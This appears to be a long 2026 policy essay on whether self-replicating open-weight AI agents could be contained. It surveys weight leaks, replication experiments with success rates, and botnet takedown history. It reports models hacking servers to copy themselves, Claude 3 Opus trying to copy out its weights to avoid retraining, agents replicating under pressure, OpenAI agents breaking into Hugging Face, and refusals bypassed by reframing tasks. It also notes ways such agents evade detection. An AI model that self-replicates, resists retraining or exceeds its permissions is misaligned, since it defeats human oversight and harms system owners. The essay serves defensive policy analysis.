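Stealing access to a closed model is less serious than stealing its weights, because closing the account would end the access. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in April 2026 a few members of a private online forum began using Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced a limited test of it. They reportedly got in with the credentials of a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors.

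Weights have also leaked, as Llama's did in 2023. In early 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early-access customers had leaked a compressed copy of an older model. The weights could therefore leak without a breach of Mistral's own security.

A thief can copy a closed model's weights in less time than developers took to notice intrusions in 2026. Copying a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is 2,800 gigabytes, over a connection of one gigabit per second would take a little over six hours. OpenAI took nine days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its agents. Developers surely guard their weights more closely than their test machines, and OpenAI's report does not describe any theft of weights. Developers can also limit how much data leaves their systems. If no more than 10 gigabytes a day could get out unnoticed, the same theft would take 280 days.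 Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun to use such limits.

A thief who wants an advantage over rivals will probably keep the copy secret and run it on a few well-guarded machines. In the earlier example, this looks more like adding a sixth operator than adding a thousand. But if the thief publishes the weights, the model becomes as hard to shut down as Kimi.

### Stopped late or never stopped

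In the earlier example, a lost agent did $1,000 of damage a day. We can see how much a slow off switch is worth by replacing the two-day stop with the delays from 2026. The right-hand column assumes that the number of copies doubles at the end of each month and that every copy of a closed agent still relies on its developer's service.

| When someone stops the agent | Damage in the first year, one copy | Damage in the first year, copies double monthly |
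|---|---|---|
| After 2 days | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| After 9 days | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| After 8 weeks | $56,000 | about $82,000 |
| After 7 months | about $213,000 | about $3.9 million |
| Never | $365,000 | about $125 million |

A developer that takes seven months to act prevents only about 40% of the first year's harm from a single agent doing steady damage. If the population of agents is growing, the developer prevents about 97% of the harm, because most of it would come in the last few months of the year. Supporters of central oversight worry mainly about growth, so for them the difference between closed and open-weight models is still very large, even if shutdown is slow.

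The gap is much smaller for harm that happens quickly. The agents went from their first command on Hugging Face's servers to administrator-level access in less than 13 hours. If an agent shuts down a power grid or wipes a hospital's records in an afternoon, its developer's ability to stop it the following week matters little. Closed models may still be safer in such cases, but only because their developers can block a dangerous action before it happens.

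A late shutdown also helps prevent the next incident. OpenAI locked away the weights of its research model, so nobody should be able to start another thousand agents on it. Moonshot could not have done the same if the agents had been running on Kimi.

The largest figure in the table, however, depends on an open-weight agent that can keep finding machines and copying itself for a year.

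## Can open-weight agents keep themselves running and copy themselves?

The $125 million estimate assumed that a lost agent's copies double every month for a year. For that to happen, each copy needs a machine with a working installation of the model, and either the money to rent that machine or the skill to hijack someone else's. It also has to keep running long enough to make the next copy.

AISI drew up a similar list for RepliBench, a 2025 set of 86 tasks in 20 groups. Its list also includes stealing the model's weights, a step an open-weight agent can skip.

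### From a threat model to the first copies

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) describes the danger of agents that gain resources, multiply and evade shutdown. According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, a machine-written summary, METR thought it would probably be impractical for authorities to shut down well-hidden groups of such agents. METR still gave low priority to a dedicated test threshold for replication and concentrated on general autonomy.

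RepliBench gave some support to that choice. None of the five leading models that AISI tested posed a credible threat of replicating. They could do many of the separate steps, but they struggled to pass cloud companies' identity checks and to set up agents that would last.

In March 2025, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested had copied themselves without human help. One open-weight model with 32 billion parameters succeeded in 70% of trials, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). But computer viruses have copied themselves for decades, and these agents already had access to the machine they were copying to, so they only had to move some files, start a program and fix any errors.

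### Breaking in and leaving a copy behind

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research made the task harder in May 2026. Their agent started on one server and had to break into a second, install a model and its agent program there, and get the new copy to answer a request. The researchers had built one deliberately simple flaw into the second server's web application. They told the agent the server's address and what to do, then let it work without further help.

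The table shows results for Anthropic's Claude models and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. It leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Took control of the second server | Left a working copy there |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 36% | 0% |
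| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 33% |

GPT-5.4 also reached 33%, while GPT-5, released seven months earlier, never succeeded.

Only the Qwen models copied themselves. Claude is a closed model, so the researchers had it install the largest Qwen model instead. The 81% therefore measures how well a strong agent can install an open-weight model. It is a reasonable indication of how well open-weight agents will copy themselves once they catch up with Opus 4.6.

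If refusals count as failures, the rate falls to 72% for Opus 4.6, 27% for Qwen3.6-27B and 15% for GPT-5.4. For an open-weight model, the rate that excludes refusals is more useful, since the model's owner can train the refusals away. In these tests, describing the task as a hacking competition or a safety test was sometimes enough to prevent a refusal. The samples were small. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 runs, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 47%.

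For most of these models, the steps after the break-in were harder than the break-in itself. Opus 4.5 took control of the server in every run but produced a working copy in only one run in six. Late failures usually happened because the file transfer timed out or the agent reached the limit on how much text it can work with at once. Better agent software might fix both problems without changing the model.

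### Copies that make copies

A population grows only if the copies can also copy themselves. After the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model had installed itself on servers, Air and colleagues set the copies to work on new targets. The success rate fell from 19% at the first step to 9% at the second and 6% at the third.

In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a rented machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy reached one in Finland, and the next reached one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and then the researchers ended it. They report one such chain, which shows that a model can copy itself repeatedly across machines but not how often it would succeed.

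An agent could still spread with a low success rate. At 33%, a copy needs three attempts on average to produce another, and at 6% it needs about 17. A successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so even the weaker agent could produce a new copy within a day if it always had another easy target.

The researchers expect finding those targets to be the main bottleneck outside a laboratory. The 122-billion-parameter model takes up about 119 gigabytes and needs two H100 chips. The smaller Qwen models need one data-center chip or a very good gaming card. Few internet-facing servers have either, and the researchers did not test whether an agent could find one that it can reach and break into.

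Another group has built a prototype virus that uses an open-weight model to attack computers and runs the model on those computers' graphics chips. The group includes researchers from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and ServiceNow, according to Clark in *Import AI 467*. Such a virus has no computing bill, but it needs machines with suitable chips.

AI companies have been paying less formal attention to replication while their models have got better at it. Anthropic once treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards in its safety policy, but downgraded it in 2024 and dropped it as a trigger in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer delays releases. These changes are easier to defend for a closed model, which would have to steal its own weights to copy itself. For an open-weight model, the developer's tests before release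 are the last chance to find out whether it can spread.

### Fifteen TV boxes

An agent that could run on cheap household devices could spread to far more places. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), an Anthropic study published on October 12, tested whether this could work.

The researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each. Each box had 4 gigabytes of memory, far too little for Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight Google model with 26 billion parameters. So they split the model by layers, the successive stages of its calculation, and put two layers on each box. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), the boxes worked in turn, each passing its result to the next over a local network. Together they produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, a 1,000-token reply, about 750 words, takes 43 minutes.

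People set up those machines, so the researchers also tested whether an AI could handle unfamiliar hardware. They had the small open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B install another model, Llama 3.1 8B, on nine kinds of device, including a Mac, a PC with a gaming graphics card and a small hobbyist computer. Qwen got Llama running on eight of them, according to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. This ability would be the main difference between an AI worm and an ordinary one, which usually fails on any system its author did not plan for.

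The 9-billion-parameter model had a success rate of only 45% at first. The researchers then had each agent that got stuck leave notes for its replacement on what it had tried and which errors had occurred. Over six generations the success rate rose to between 61% and 84%, with no change to the model's weights. Letting the small model query Claude Opus 4.8 for advice did not help, apparently because it could not formulate useful questions.

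The last experiment combined the steps. The researchers started an agent running on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in a sealed-off network of eight simulated Android devices. It had to find the other devices, gain access to them, install Llama 3.1 8B and start the next generation. In four of five trials it reached all eight devices, and in the fifth it reached seven.

The devices were easy to get into because they accepted connections without a login. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, notes that the researchers call their results an upper bound for this reason, and quotes them as saying "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

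Another gap is that GLM-5.2 did the difficult work but installed a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B. GLM-5.2 itself is far too large for a TV box. Shutting down the servers running GLM-5.2 would presumably have stopped the worm, leaving the devices with a model that could not continue by itself. A replicator without this weak point would need a small model that can do the whole job.

### Whether small models will catch up by New Year

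When Zhou and Freeman wrote, models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. They projected that, at the historical rate of improvement, models of this size would match GLM-5.2's replication ability by the end of 2026. Small models that spread by carrying their own weights might follow soon after.

Palisade's results make the projection look reasonable for models near the top of that range. Qwen3.6-27B had already completed a whole chain in May, though it ran on data-center chips and was given each target's address.

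*Self-Replicating Language Models* (November 2026) tested whether models could write a self-replicator, and counted a success only if the copy's own copy worked. Five flagship models and two open-weight models of about 30 billion parameters, Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B, succeeded. The researchers also ran 18 models of up to 30 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits, on their own computers. None of those succeeded, though the compression may have hurt some of them. Still, models seem to need about 30 billion parameters to succeed, which is more than a single cheap device can hold.

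Saxton tried the other extreme, a model small enough for one cheap device. He put Google's 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on the small computer that controls his house lights. The model wrote 13 tokens a second and passed six of eight simple checks. But when he asked it to switch on a garage light that was not on its list of permitted devices, it issued the command anyway, though he had not connected the model to any real lights. The 4-billion-parameter version didn't fit in the computer's spare memory. For now, a household device can run a weak model alone at a usable speed or a fifteenth of a better one very slowly.

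### What two million TV boxes would add up to

At its peak, the criminal botnet Kimwolf (a network of hijacked machines under one operator) had over two million devices, mostly cheap TV boxes and routers. According to 华尔街见闻, Zhou and Freeman estimated that an AI worm with as many devices could run 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model. Together, the copies would produce 80,000 tokens a second, as much as 40 H100 chips would.

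The number of copies is right, but the speed doesn't follow from it:

2,000,000 devices ÷ 15 per copy ≈ 133,000 copies

133,000 copies × 0.39 tokens a second ≈ 52,000 tokens a second

Each group of boxes would have to produce 0.6 tokens a second to reach 80,000 tokens a second in total, so the original calculation may have been based on somewhat faster hardware. The comparison with 40 H100s implies 2,000 tokens a second per chip, so 52,000 tokens a second is the output of 26 chips.

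Even 26 H100s is probably an overestimate. Many cheap routers have much less memory than a TV box. The 15 boxes in the experiment also shared a local network, while hijacked boxes would be in different homes. If each handover between boxes took an extra twentieth of a second over the internet, the speed would fall from 0.39 to 0.30 tokens a second. Reliability would be a bigger problem. If each box were online 95% of the time (an invented figure), all 15 boxes in a group would be available only 46% of the time. Together, the delays and outages would reduce the whole botnet's output to that of about nine H100s. Spare boxes could recover some of this output, but the botnet would then run fewer copies.

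Air and colleagues put the rent for two H100s at $5 to $8 an hour, so 26 of them would cost $65 to $104 an hour. A criminal who wanted only computing power could rent as much for about $2,500 a day or less, without infecting two million devices. The botnet is attractive because no rental company can cut off its computing power.

The slow speed also limits how fast the agents could spread. If installing a new group took 100,000 tokens of writing (again an invented figure), it would take about three days, which fits the researchers' estimate that the population would double within days. A single group would need 17 doublings, or about seven weeks, to reach 133,000 copies. That is much faster than the monthly doubling in the earlier damage example. But it assumes that nobody fixes or cleans up the devices in that time, and growth would slow anyway as the agents ran out of easy targets.

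### Paying the rent

An agent that rents its hardware needs an income. These are the costs at the prices that Air and colleagues give, with the figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro scaled up from the price of two H100s:

| Model | Hardware | Rent per week |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | One A100 | $168–$336 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Two H100s | $840–$1,344 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Forty H100s | $16,800–$26,880 |

The blog-writing agent that Qu and colleagues describe could afford only the smallest of these models on its $200 a week, and only at the lowest price. Running Kimi for a year would cost roughly $900,000 to $1.4 million, more than most small businesses could spare.

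Agents can cut the cost a great deal by sharing a server, which can answer requests from many agents at once. If a hundred of them used the same copy of Kimi, each would have to bring in only $168 to $269 a week, but one closed account would stop them all. An agent could also buy access to an open-weight model from a company that hosts it, which is cheaper still, but the company could cut the agent off.

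Evidence on what agents can earn is thin. In 2025 Anthropic let Claude run a small automated store in its office for about a month, and it lost money. Models have improved so much since then that this is weak evidence about today's agents. But the store was also an easier test than a sovereign agent would face, because Anthropic paid for the model and covered the losses. Each new copy of an agent would also have to find new customers or share the existing work with the other copies.

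Crime might pay better. An agent that steals its computing doesn't need customers to pay for it, but has to keep breaking into machines.

### Would a real network be harder?

Many security experts were unimpressed by the Palisade study because its targets were so weak. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports that one of them, Jamieson O'Reilly, compared the test environments to "soft jelly". Air and colleagues largely agree that the targets were weak. Their servers had no web firewall, no limit on repeated requests and no intrusion detection. The applications also stored login details for the whole machine where an intruder could find them, which real applications rarely do.

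Agents can get into a properly run company, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face two months after the Palisade study came out. But those agents had advantages that a fugitive agent would lack. Hundreds of them worked together at OpenAI's expense, mostly on an unreleased model. If open-weight models still trail by six to seven months in cyber skills, as Epoch AI estimated in October, one that could do something similar might arrive in the first half of 2027. It might come somewhat later, because the lag is measured against models that companies have released.

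A company that watches its network could notice such a large transfer. To send 119 gigabytes in an hour, a server has to sustain more than 260 megabits a second, and a new program then keeps chips busy. Noticing this would be harder at a company that works with AI, where staff move models every day. The agents in the study also used several transfer methods and set up each copy differently, so defenders would have no single pattern to look for.

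In some runs, the agent downloaded the model from Hugging Face without being told to, instead of copying it from the first server. This is an easy way for an open-weight agent to be less conspicuous, because a TV box that receives several gigabytes may just be streaming a film, while sending out that much would be unusual.

Air and colleagues argue that copies would appear faster than people could respond, since each takes under an hour to make and companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. The comparison is a bit unfair because the 10-day median describes ordinary intruders, who try to stay quiet. A worm that attacks a new machine every hour gives defenders many more chances to spot it.

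Other skeptics doubt that AI adds much to the threat. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, calls the threat less novel than it seems. In the Kimwolf case, for example, attackers hijacked two million devices without a language model on any of them. A conventional worm is a small file that spreads quickly, while an AI worm has to carry or download gigabytes and then run its model for hours. AI would be worth that burden mainly on machines that conventional malware can't handle, or after defenders have blocked the conventional methods.

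### Would an agent try, and would it last?

In the Palisade and Anthropic experiments, people told the agents to spread. Experts who spoke to Live Science worry less about AI getting out of control than about criminals who use agents to automate known hacking techniques. Criminals can write the instruction to spread into the prompt, and so can the people Ball has met who want to release a sovereign agent. In the Canada-to-India chain, each copy passed the original prompt on to the next.

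Agents have rarely tried to replicate without some prodding. AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations up to 2025, even though the models' success rate on its replication tasks had risen from 5% to 60% in two years. Air and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers provoked attempts. In one, Claude 3 Opus tried to copy its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents that said its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% without that training. In another, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they controlled a cluster of machines and were under pressure to keep a service running. A 2026 risk report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory uses escape scenarios to test whether agents multiply their resources or act to survive.

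The second experiment is more worrying for open-weight agents because the behavior it examined requires no special training or threat of replacement. An agent with a long task and access to spare machines may start another copy of itself to help with the work. If its owner has stopped paying attention, nobody will tell it to remove the copy afterward.

Much less is known about whether the copies would last. *SOCK* (Raizada and Chavarria, 2025) graded models separately on whether they could replicate and whether the replication persisted in different computing environments. It found "significant obstacles" to persistence, including agents losing track of earlier information. Those results are over a year old, and notes like those in the Anthropic study may offer one way around that problem. But passing on installation tips is much easier than keeping a server running through updates, unpaid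 bills and password changes.

### No known case in the wild

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an agent copying its own model onto other people's machines outside a laboratory. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got into real servers, but their weights stayed at OpenAI. Spore.fun's agents create successors, but people designed the project for that purpose. A few small replicators could be running unnoticed, since developers took months to discover some of their own agents' intrusions. A population large enough to do serious damage would be much easier to notice.

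Open-weight agents can already install working copies of themselves on machines with suitable chips, and they succeed often enough to keep spreading if easy targets are plentiful. A frugal agent running a small model might just about cover its costs, though nobody has shown one doing so for long. An agent running a model as large as Kimi would probably have to share the model or steal computing power.

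Agents have not been shown to find and take over real machines one after another, and this is probably what holds replicators back today. Doing so depends on hacking skill, which is improving quickly. Of the abilities a replicator needs, persistence has the least evidence. The damage example assumes that copies double every month for a year. That is slow by laboratory standards, but the chain from Canada to India ran for less than three hours, and nobody was trying to stop it.

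## Can agents be stopped without an off switch?

The internet has survived computer worms even though nobody has an off switch for them. Supporters of decentralization expect that many defenders, each removing the copies they can reach, would similarly keep the population of runaway agents small. Whether this would work depends on how fast the agents multiply and how fast people can remove them.

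### How fast defenders would have to work

Suppose a population of agents grows at a rate *r* per day and defenders remove copies at a rate *d* per day. If N₀ copies are running at the start, the number after *t* days is

N₀ × e^((r − d) × t)

The population shrinks only if *d* is greater than *r*. If the copies double every three days when nobody removes them, in line with Anthropic's estimate of a doubling within days, *r* is about 0.23. Defenders then have to remove about a fifth of all running copies every day to keep the number steady. The table shows an illustrative outbreak that starts with 1,000 copies.

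| Removal rate per day | Copies after 30 days |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 1 million |
| 0.1 | about 51,000 |
| 0.3 | about 126 |

A removal rate of 0.1 prevents about 95% of the copies that would otherwise exist, but the population still grows fiftyfold in a month.

As a rule of thumb, defenders have to find the typical copy in less time than the population takes to double. If they took 10 days, the median time companies take to detect an intrusion, they would remove copies at a rate of only about 0.07 per day, less than a third of the rate they need.

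Starting late also makes removal take longer. At a removal rate of 0.3, reducing 1,000 copies to the last one takes about 100 days, or about 200 if the defenders start a month late. If they lose interest when 126 copies remain, the population is back to 1,000 nine days later.

The formula assumes that both rates stay constant, but growth would slow as the agents ran out of usable machines. Removal might also slow, because the last copies are probably the best hidden.

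### What it took to contain Conficker

The best-documented campaign against a self-spreading program targeted Conficker, a worm that infected millions of Windows computers. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, draws on interviews with 15 of the people who fought it.

On October 23, 2008, Microsoft released a security update for the flaw that Conficker would use, about four weeks before the worm appeared. The worm spread quickly anyway, and an estimated 30% of Windows computers still lacked the update in January. One research institute's sensors recorded infection attempts rising from 3,000 to 115,000 an hour in the first 15 hours, doubling about every three hours.

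Each day, every infected machine used a formula to generate 250 web addresses and checked them for new instructions. The worm's author had to register only one of these to reach the botnet. But researchers worked out the formula, so they could list each day's addresses in advance and register them first.

By February 2009 this had grown into the Conficker Working Group. Its members included Microsoft, the companies that run .com, .org and .info, antivirus firms such as Symantec and F-Secure, researchers at Georgia Tech, and the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that tracks botnets. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, waived its registration fees. The Chinese authorities agreed to block the addresses ending in .cn.

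The author soon responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day across the domains of more than 100 countries. The group had less than three weeks to persuade registries around the world to help, and most did. But it missed two addresses in March, and nearly a million machines updated to the new version. That version could also pass updates directly between machines. In April the author used this channel to install fake antivirus software, which the group could not prevent by blocking addresses.

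Members of the group considered keeping the author from gaining control of the botnet their biggest success. Their biggest failure was in cleaning up infected machines. A year after the worm appeared, between five and thirteen million machines still had an early version of it.

Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, measured how quickly those machines disappeared. After the peak, infections fell by 37% a year in the median country, or roughly 0.13% a day. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. Germany, Japan and several other countries had set up national programs to help people clean their computers, but the researchers found no sign that these helped.

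The 0.13% is the net decline after new infections, so actual removal was somewhat faster. Symantec estimated in May 2009 that the worm was infecting 50,000 machines a day, including some reinfections. The total was not yet shrinking, so owners were probably cleaning at most 50,000 machines a day, or about 1% of those infected. Defenders in the illustrative outbreak need to remove about 20% a day.

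The comparison is a little unfair to the defenders. Conficker did little visible harm once the group had cut off its author, and internet providers may have decided that it wasn't worth phoning customers about. They would presumably try harder against an agent that was emptying bank accounts. But two North American providers that did notify customers told Asghari and colleagues that some repeatedly ignored the warnings and others were soon infected again.

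### Taking down Kimwolf

Authorities and companies now act against botnets much more forcefully. In about four months, the network operator Lumen blocked traffic to more than 550 command servers used by Kimwolf, the botnet of mostly cheap TV boxes, and its predecessor Aisuru, according to FastNetMon's *End may be near for Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets after large-scale* (2026). In January 2026 the security firm Synthient published the flaw that Kimwolf was using to spread, which slowed the botnet somewhat, according to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2026).

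On March 19, American, Canadian and German authorities seized domains and servers to disrupt Kimwolf, Aisuru and two other botnets, which together had hijacked over three million devices. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* lists some 20 companies and nonprofits that helped. In May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf, KrebsOnSecurity reported.

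Bitsight's *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?* reports that Aisuru's daily attack volume fell by about 66% after the operation, but the botnet kept attacking. A newer version of Kimwolf finds its command server through the Ethereum blockchain, where no company can delete the entry, and falls back on the anonymity network Tor if that fails. CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* reports that this version had been active since February, a month before the seizures. It is unclear whether the same people made both versions.

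Defenders can sometimes break even a botnet that has no central server. Machines infected with Sality passed orders directly to each other, which helped the botnet survive for 23 years and infect over 11 million devices, according to CyberScoop. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* describes how the security company and its partners cut Sality's operator off from more than 15,000 machines on August 31, 2026, by adding their own machines to the network. CyberInsider reports that Sality never checked who was joining and that the malware is still on the infected computers.

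Speed and timing also matter. In May 2026 CrowdStrike, Google and Shadowserver simultaneously cut all four command channels of Glassworm, a botnet that targets software developers, according to CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm*. Blocking the channels one at a time would have let the operators use the others to recover. Earlier reports had suggested that Glassworm was unkillable because it hid its instructions on a blockchain, according to iTnews' *CrowdStrike, Google slay 'unkillable' Glassworm botnet targeting devs*.

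### An agent has no one to cut off

In all of these cases, defenders won by cutting the operator off from the infected machines. That wouldn't stop an agent that carries its own model and goal, because it doesn't need instructions from an operator. An arrest wouldn't stop it either if its owner has lost control of it or died.

The closest precedent is probably Mozi, a botnet of routers, cameras and similar devices. Each infected device stores the malware and passes it on, so there is no central download site to close. In late 2023 somebody, perhaps its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent out an update meant to shut it down. In *MoZombie*, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen monitored the network for ten months and still found an average of about 12,500 infected devices a day. Another team had counted about 17,000 in 2022. Mozi seems to have had no maintainers since the update, but it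 still exploits the same old flaws, and new infections roughly balance removals.

An agent could improve itself. Conficker's author released five versions in about five months, each partly in response to the defenders' actions. A capable agent could rewrite its methods within hours, and different copies could try different methods. Agents could also avoid Sality's mistake by using cryptographic signatures to recognize each other.

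Some of the differences favor the defenders, though. Conficker could run unnoticed on almost any Windows computer of the time, whereas an agent needs an unusual machine and makes it run hot. Owners of expensive AI chips tend to notice when someone else is using them.

Agents also act on what they read, so people can mislead them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face largely because they had misunderstood how their test worked. Defenders could exploit this by planting fake passwords or setting up decoy servers that look like easy targets. Decoys also work on conventional worms, but an agent might recommend the decoy server to its copies.

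### Cutting off what agents need

Defenders can stop an agent without finding its program if they take away something it depends on. The most obvious place to start is with cloud companies, which can close an account in minutes. Amazon Web Services, DigitalOcean and Oracle helped with the operation against Kimwolf. But an agent's account is hard to recognize, because a server that runs a language model all night could easily belong to a startup. Stricter identity checks would help, but an agent can pay a person to pass them.

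Payment companies can catch agents that the hosts miss. PayPal was another of the companies the Justice Department thanked. Freezing an account works slowly, because an agent that has paid for a month of hosting keeps running until the month ends. It also doesn't stop an agent that pays in cryptocurrency or steals computing power. It is probably more promising to intervene where an agent converts its cryptocurrency into ordinary money, although an agent whose host accepts cryptocurrency never needs to convert it.

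Model-hosting sites such as Hugging Face can't recall downloaded copies of a model, but they can make further copying easier to detect. If a site blocked downloads of the agents' model during an outbreak, each agent would have to send the whole model from its own machine to copy itself, which a network administrator is more likely to notice. The site may also have records of which machines recently downloaded the model. Blocking downloads would also cut off honest users, so it makes more sense as a temporary measure.

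Stolen credentials are often the easiest to deal with. A company can cancel a stolen password or key, which locks out every copy of an agent that uses it, wherever the copy runs. Hugging Face did this to OpenAI's agents. Companies can also issue keys that expire after a few hours, so a stolen key soon becomes useless. Strong passwords still matter too, since one version of Conficker spread partly by trying passwords such as "123456".

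Patching lowers *r* instead. If agents spend most of their time looking for vulnerable machines and owners fix half of those machines, growth falls from 0.23 a day to about 0.12. The removal rate of 0.1 that failed badly in the table is then almost enough to hold the population steady.

Legal liability for releasing an agent makes outbreaks less frequent but does little about one that has begun. If the threat of a lawsuit persuaded half of the people behind an outbreak not to take part, and 500 copies escaped instead of 1,000, defenders would gain only three days. Preventing an outbreak altogether would help a great deal, and some of the likely culprits should be easy to identify, because people who release an agent as performance art generally want an audience. Careful criminals are harder to identify. Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest of Conficker's author,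 and nobody had publicly identified the person when the Rendon Group finished its study over a year later.

These measures also leave gaps, which matter more than the average removal rate. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 copies run on rented servers, where cloud companies remove them at a rate of 0.5 a day, and the other 500 run on hijacked machines, where the rate is 0.1. The average is 0.3, the rate that reduced the population to 126 in the table. But if copies on each kind of machine spread only to machines of the same kind, after 30 days the rented servers have no copies left and the hijacked machines have about 25,000. To contain the population, defenders have to remove copies faster than new ones appear on every kind of machine where the agents can run.

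### Do open-weight models help defenders?

Dean Ball and others argue that people need open-weight models to defend themselves against agents. There is good evidence that AI can help with this. In August 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a contest for systems that find and fix software flaws without human help. The systems found 54 of the flaws that the organizers had planted in real open-source software and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software.

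Attackers benefited from the same skills. Just Security reports that in tests by the security firm Irregular, leading models scored near zero on expert-level hacking challenges until mid-2025 and 60% by late fall.

Attackers can often start using a new tool sooner than defenders can. If an AI-written attack fails nine times out of ten, the attacker tries again. A hospital has to test a patch before installing it, because it can't accept even a small chance of crashing its equipment. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment showed that attackers can use that delay.

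Whether defenders or attackers gain first also depends on how a developer releases its model. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 mostly to vetted organizations, which gave them a chance to fix their systems before everyone else had such a model. That head start is useful because open-weight models trail closed ones by perhaps six or seven months in cyber skills. An open-weight release gives defenders and attackers the model on the same day. On timing alone, the evidence favors closed models with early access for defenders, which suits central oversight better than decentralization.

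However, defenders who rely on a closed model can lose it overnight, as many did when the US government had Fable switched off. Hugging Face had the help of an open-weight model during the July break-in, and no government could have withdrawn it. A security team can also run such a model on its own machines, without sending confidential records to another company. These are good reasons for defenders to keep a capable open-weight model as a backup, but weaker reasons to publish each new one immediately, because every release also improves the agents.

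The weakest defenders may be held back more by uninstalled updates than by a lack of better models. Asghari and colleagues found that a country's technological development and its use of pirated software explained 78% of the differences in how badly Conficker hit various countries, after adjusting for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows. Infections peaked about five and a half times higher in countries with a lot of piracy than in those with little. Microsoft had released its update before the worm existed. AI can write such an update faster, but somebody still has to install it. Perhaps agents could do that too, if owners were willing to let them change important systems unsupervised.

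### Many defenders need to work together

The opponents of the Conficker worm were independent, as supporters of decentralization say, but they also coordinated their work. Their working group had no legal authority, and hundreds of people, many of them volunteers, did the work with little help from the US government. They worked from a shared list of addresses, pooled their data at Georgia Tech on which machines were infected, and relied on the internet's single system of names, which ICANN coordinates.

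In 2008 the security firm FireEye, with some help from others, began registering the addresses that a spam botnet called Srizbi used. This kept the botnet's operators out for about two weeks, until the cost became too high and they regained control.

Coordination is especially important when one gap can undo everyone else's work. Suppose 110 registries each have to block their share of the addresses, and each succeeds on 99.9% of days. If their failures are independent, there is still about a 10% chance that at least one fails on a given day. Somebody has to check the whole list, as the Conficker group learned to do after its mistakes in March.

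Decentralists can support such a group because it doesn't need to control who may own or publish a model. CNAS wants a public-private body of this kind for sovereign agents. To be effective, it would need some power to make cloud companies and registries in many countries cut off customers within hours, often on little proof. The Conficker group shut down a few legitimate websites by mistake and restored them quickly. Some countries' registries said that blocking the addresses would break their own laws, and some later stopped cooperating. An agent could look for hosts in those countries.

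The group would also have to know how many agents there were. Machines infected with Conficker contacted addresses that the defenders had registered, so the group received daily counts. Defenders couldn't count agents this way if the agents didn't report to anyone, and they might not know whether the population was growing or shrinking.

The Institute for Security and Technology has proposed an early-warning system based on a method used by intelligence agencies. It would look for seven warning signs, including deception, attempts to avoid shutdown and unauthorized acquisition of resources. A scale would run from Level 0, at which nobody has observed any of these signs, to Level 5, at which control has failed and corrective measures no longer work. Level 4 includes widespread incidents and measurable harm. This is a sensible way to track how AI systems behave, but the levels don't measure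 how fast agents are spreading. For containment, it would also help to estimate how many copies are running, how quickly that number doubles and how long a typical copy survives.

In *When AI Agents Attack*, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) call for the European Union to monitor agents in real time. But even a quick warning helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it. The Rendon Group recommended giving security experts an official channel for alerting the US government, because those fighting Conficker had relied on personal contacts. More recently, the Australian government took 12 days to follow up on OpenAI's email about the Medicare intrusion, which is long enough for a population of agents that doubles every three days to grow sixteenfold.

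## Could computer chips carry a kill switch for open-weight AI?

A runaway agent can change its methods and move between countries, but every copy needs a chip to run on. Only a few companies design the chips that run the largest models, so some researchers want to build an off switch into the hardware, where it would work on any model, including open-weight ones.

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposed "on-chip governance" to supplement American export controls, not to stop runaway agents. It argued that export controls were weak on their own and that making them broad enough to work would harm American companies. Caleb Withers, who co-wrote the paper, later co-wrote the think tank's report on sovereign agents. Onni Aarne, another co-author, helped write the most detailed designs to date.

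### Why a stop signal is not enough

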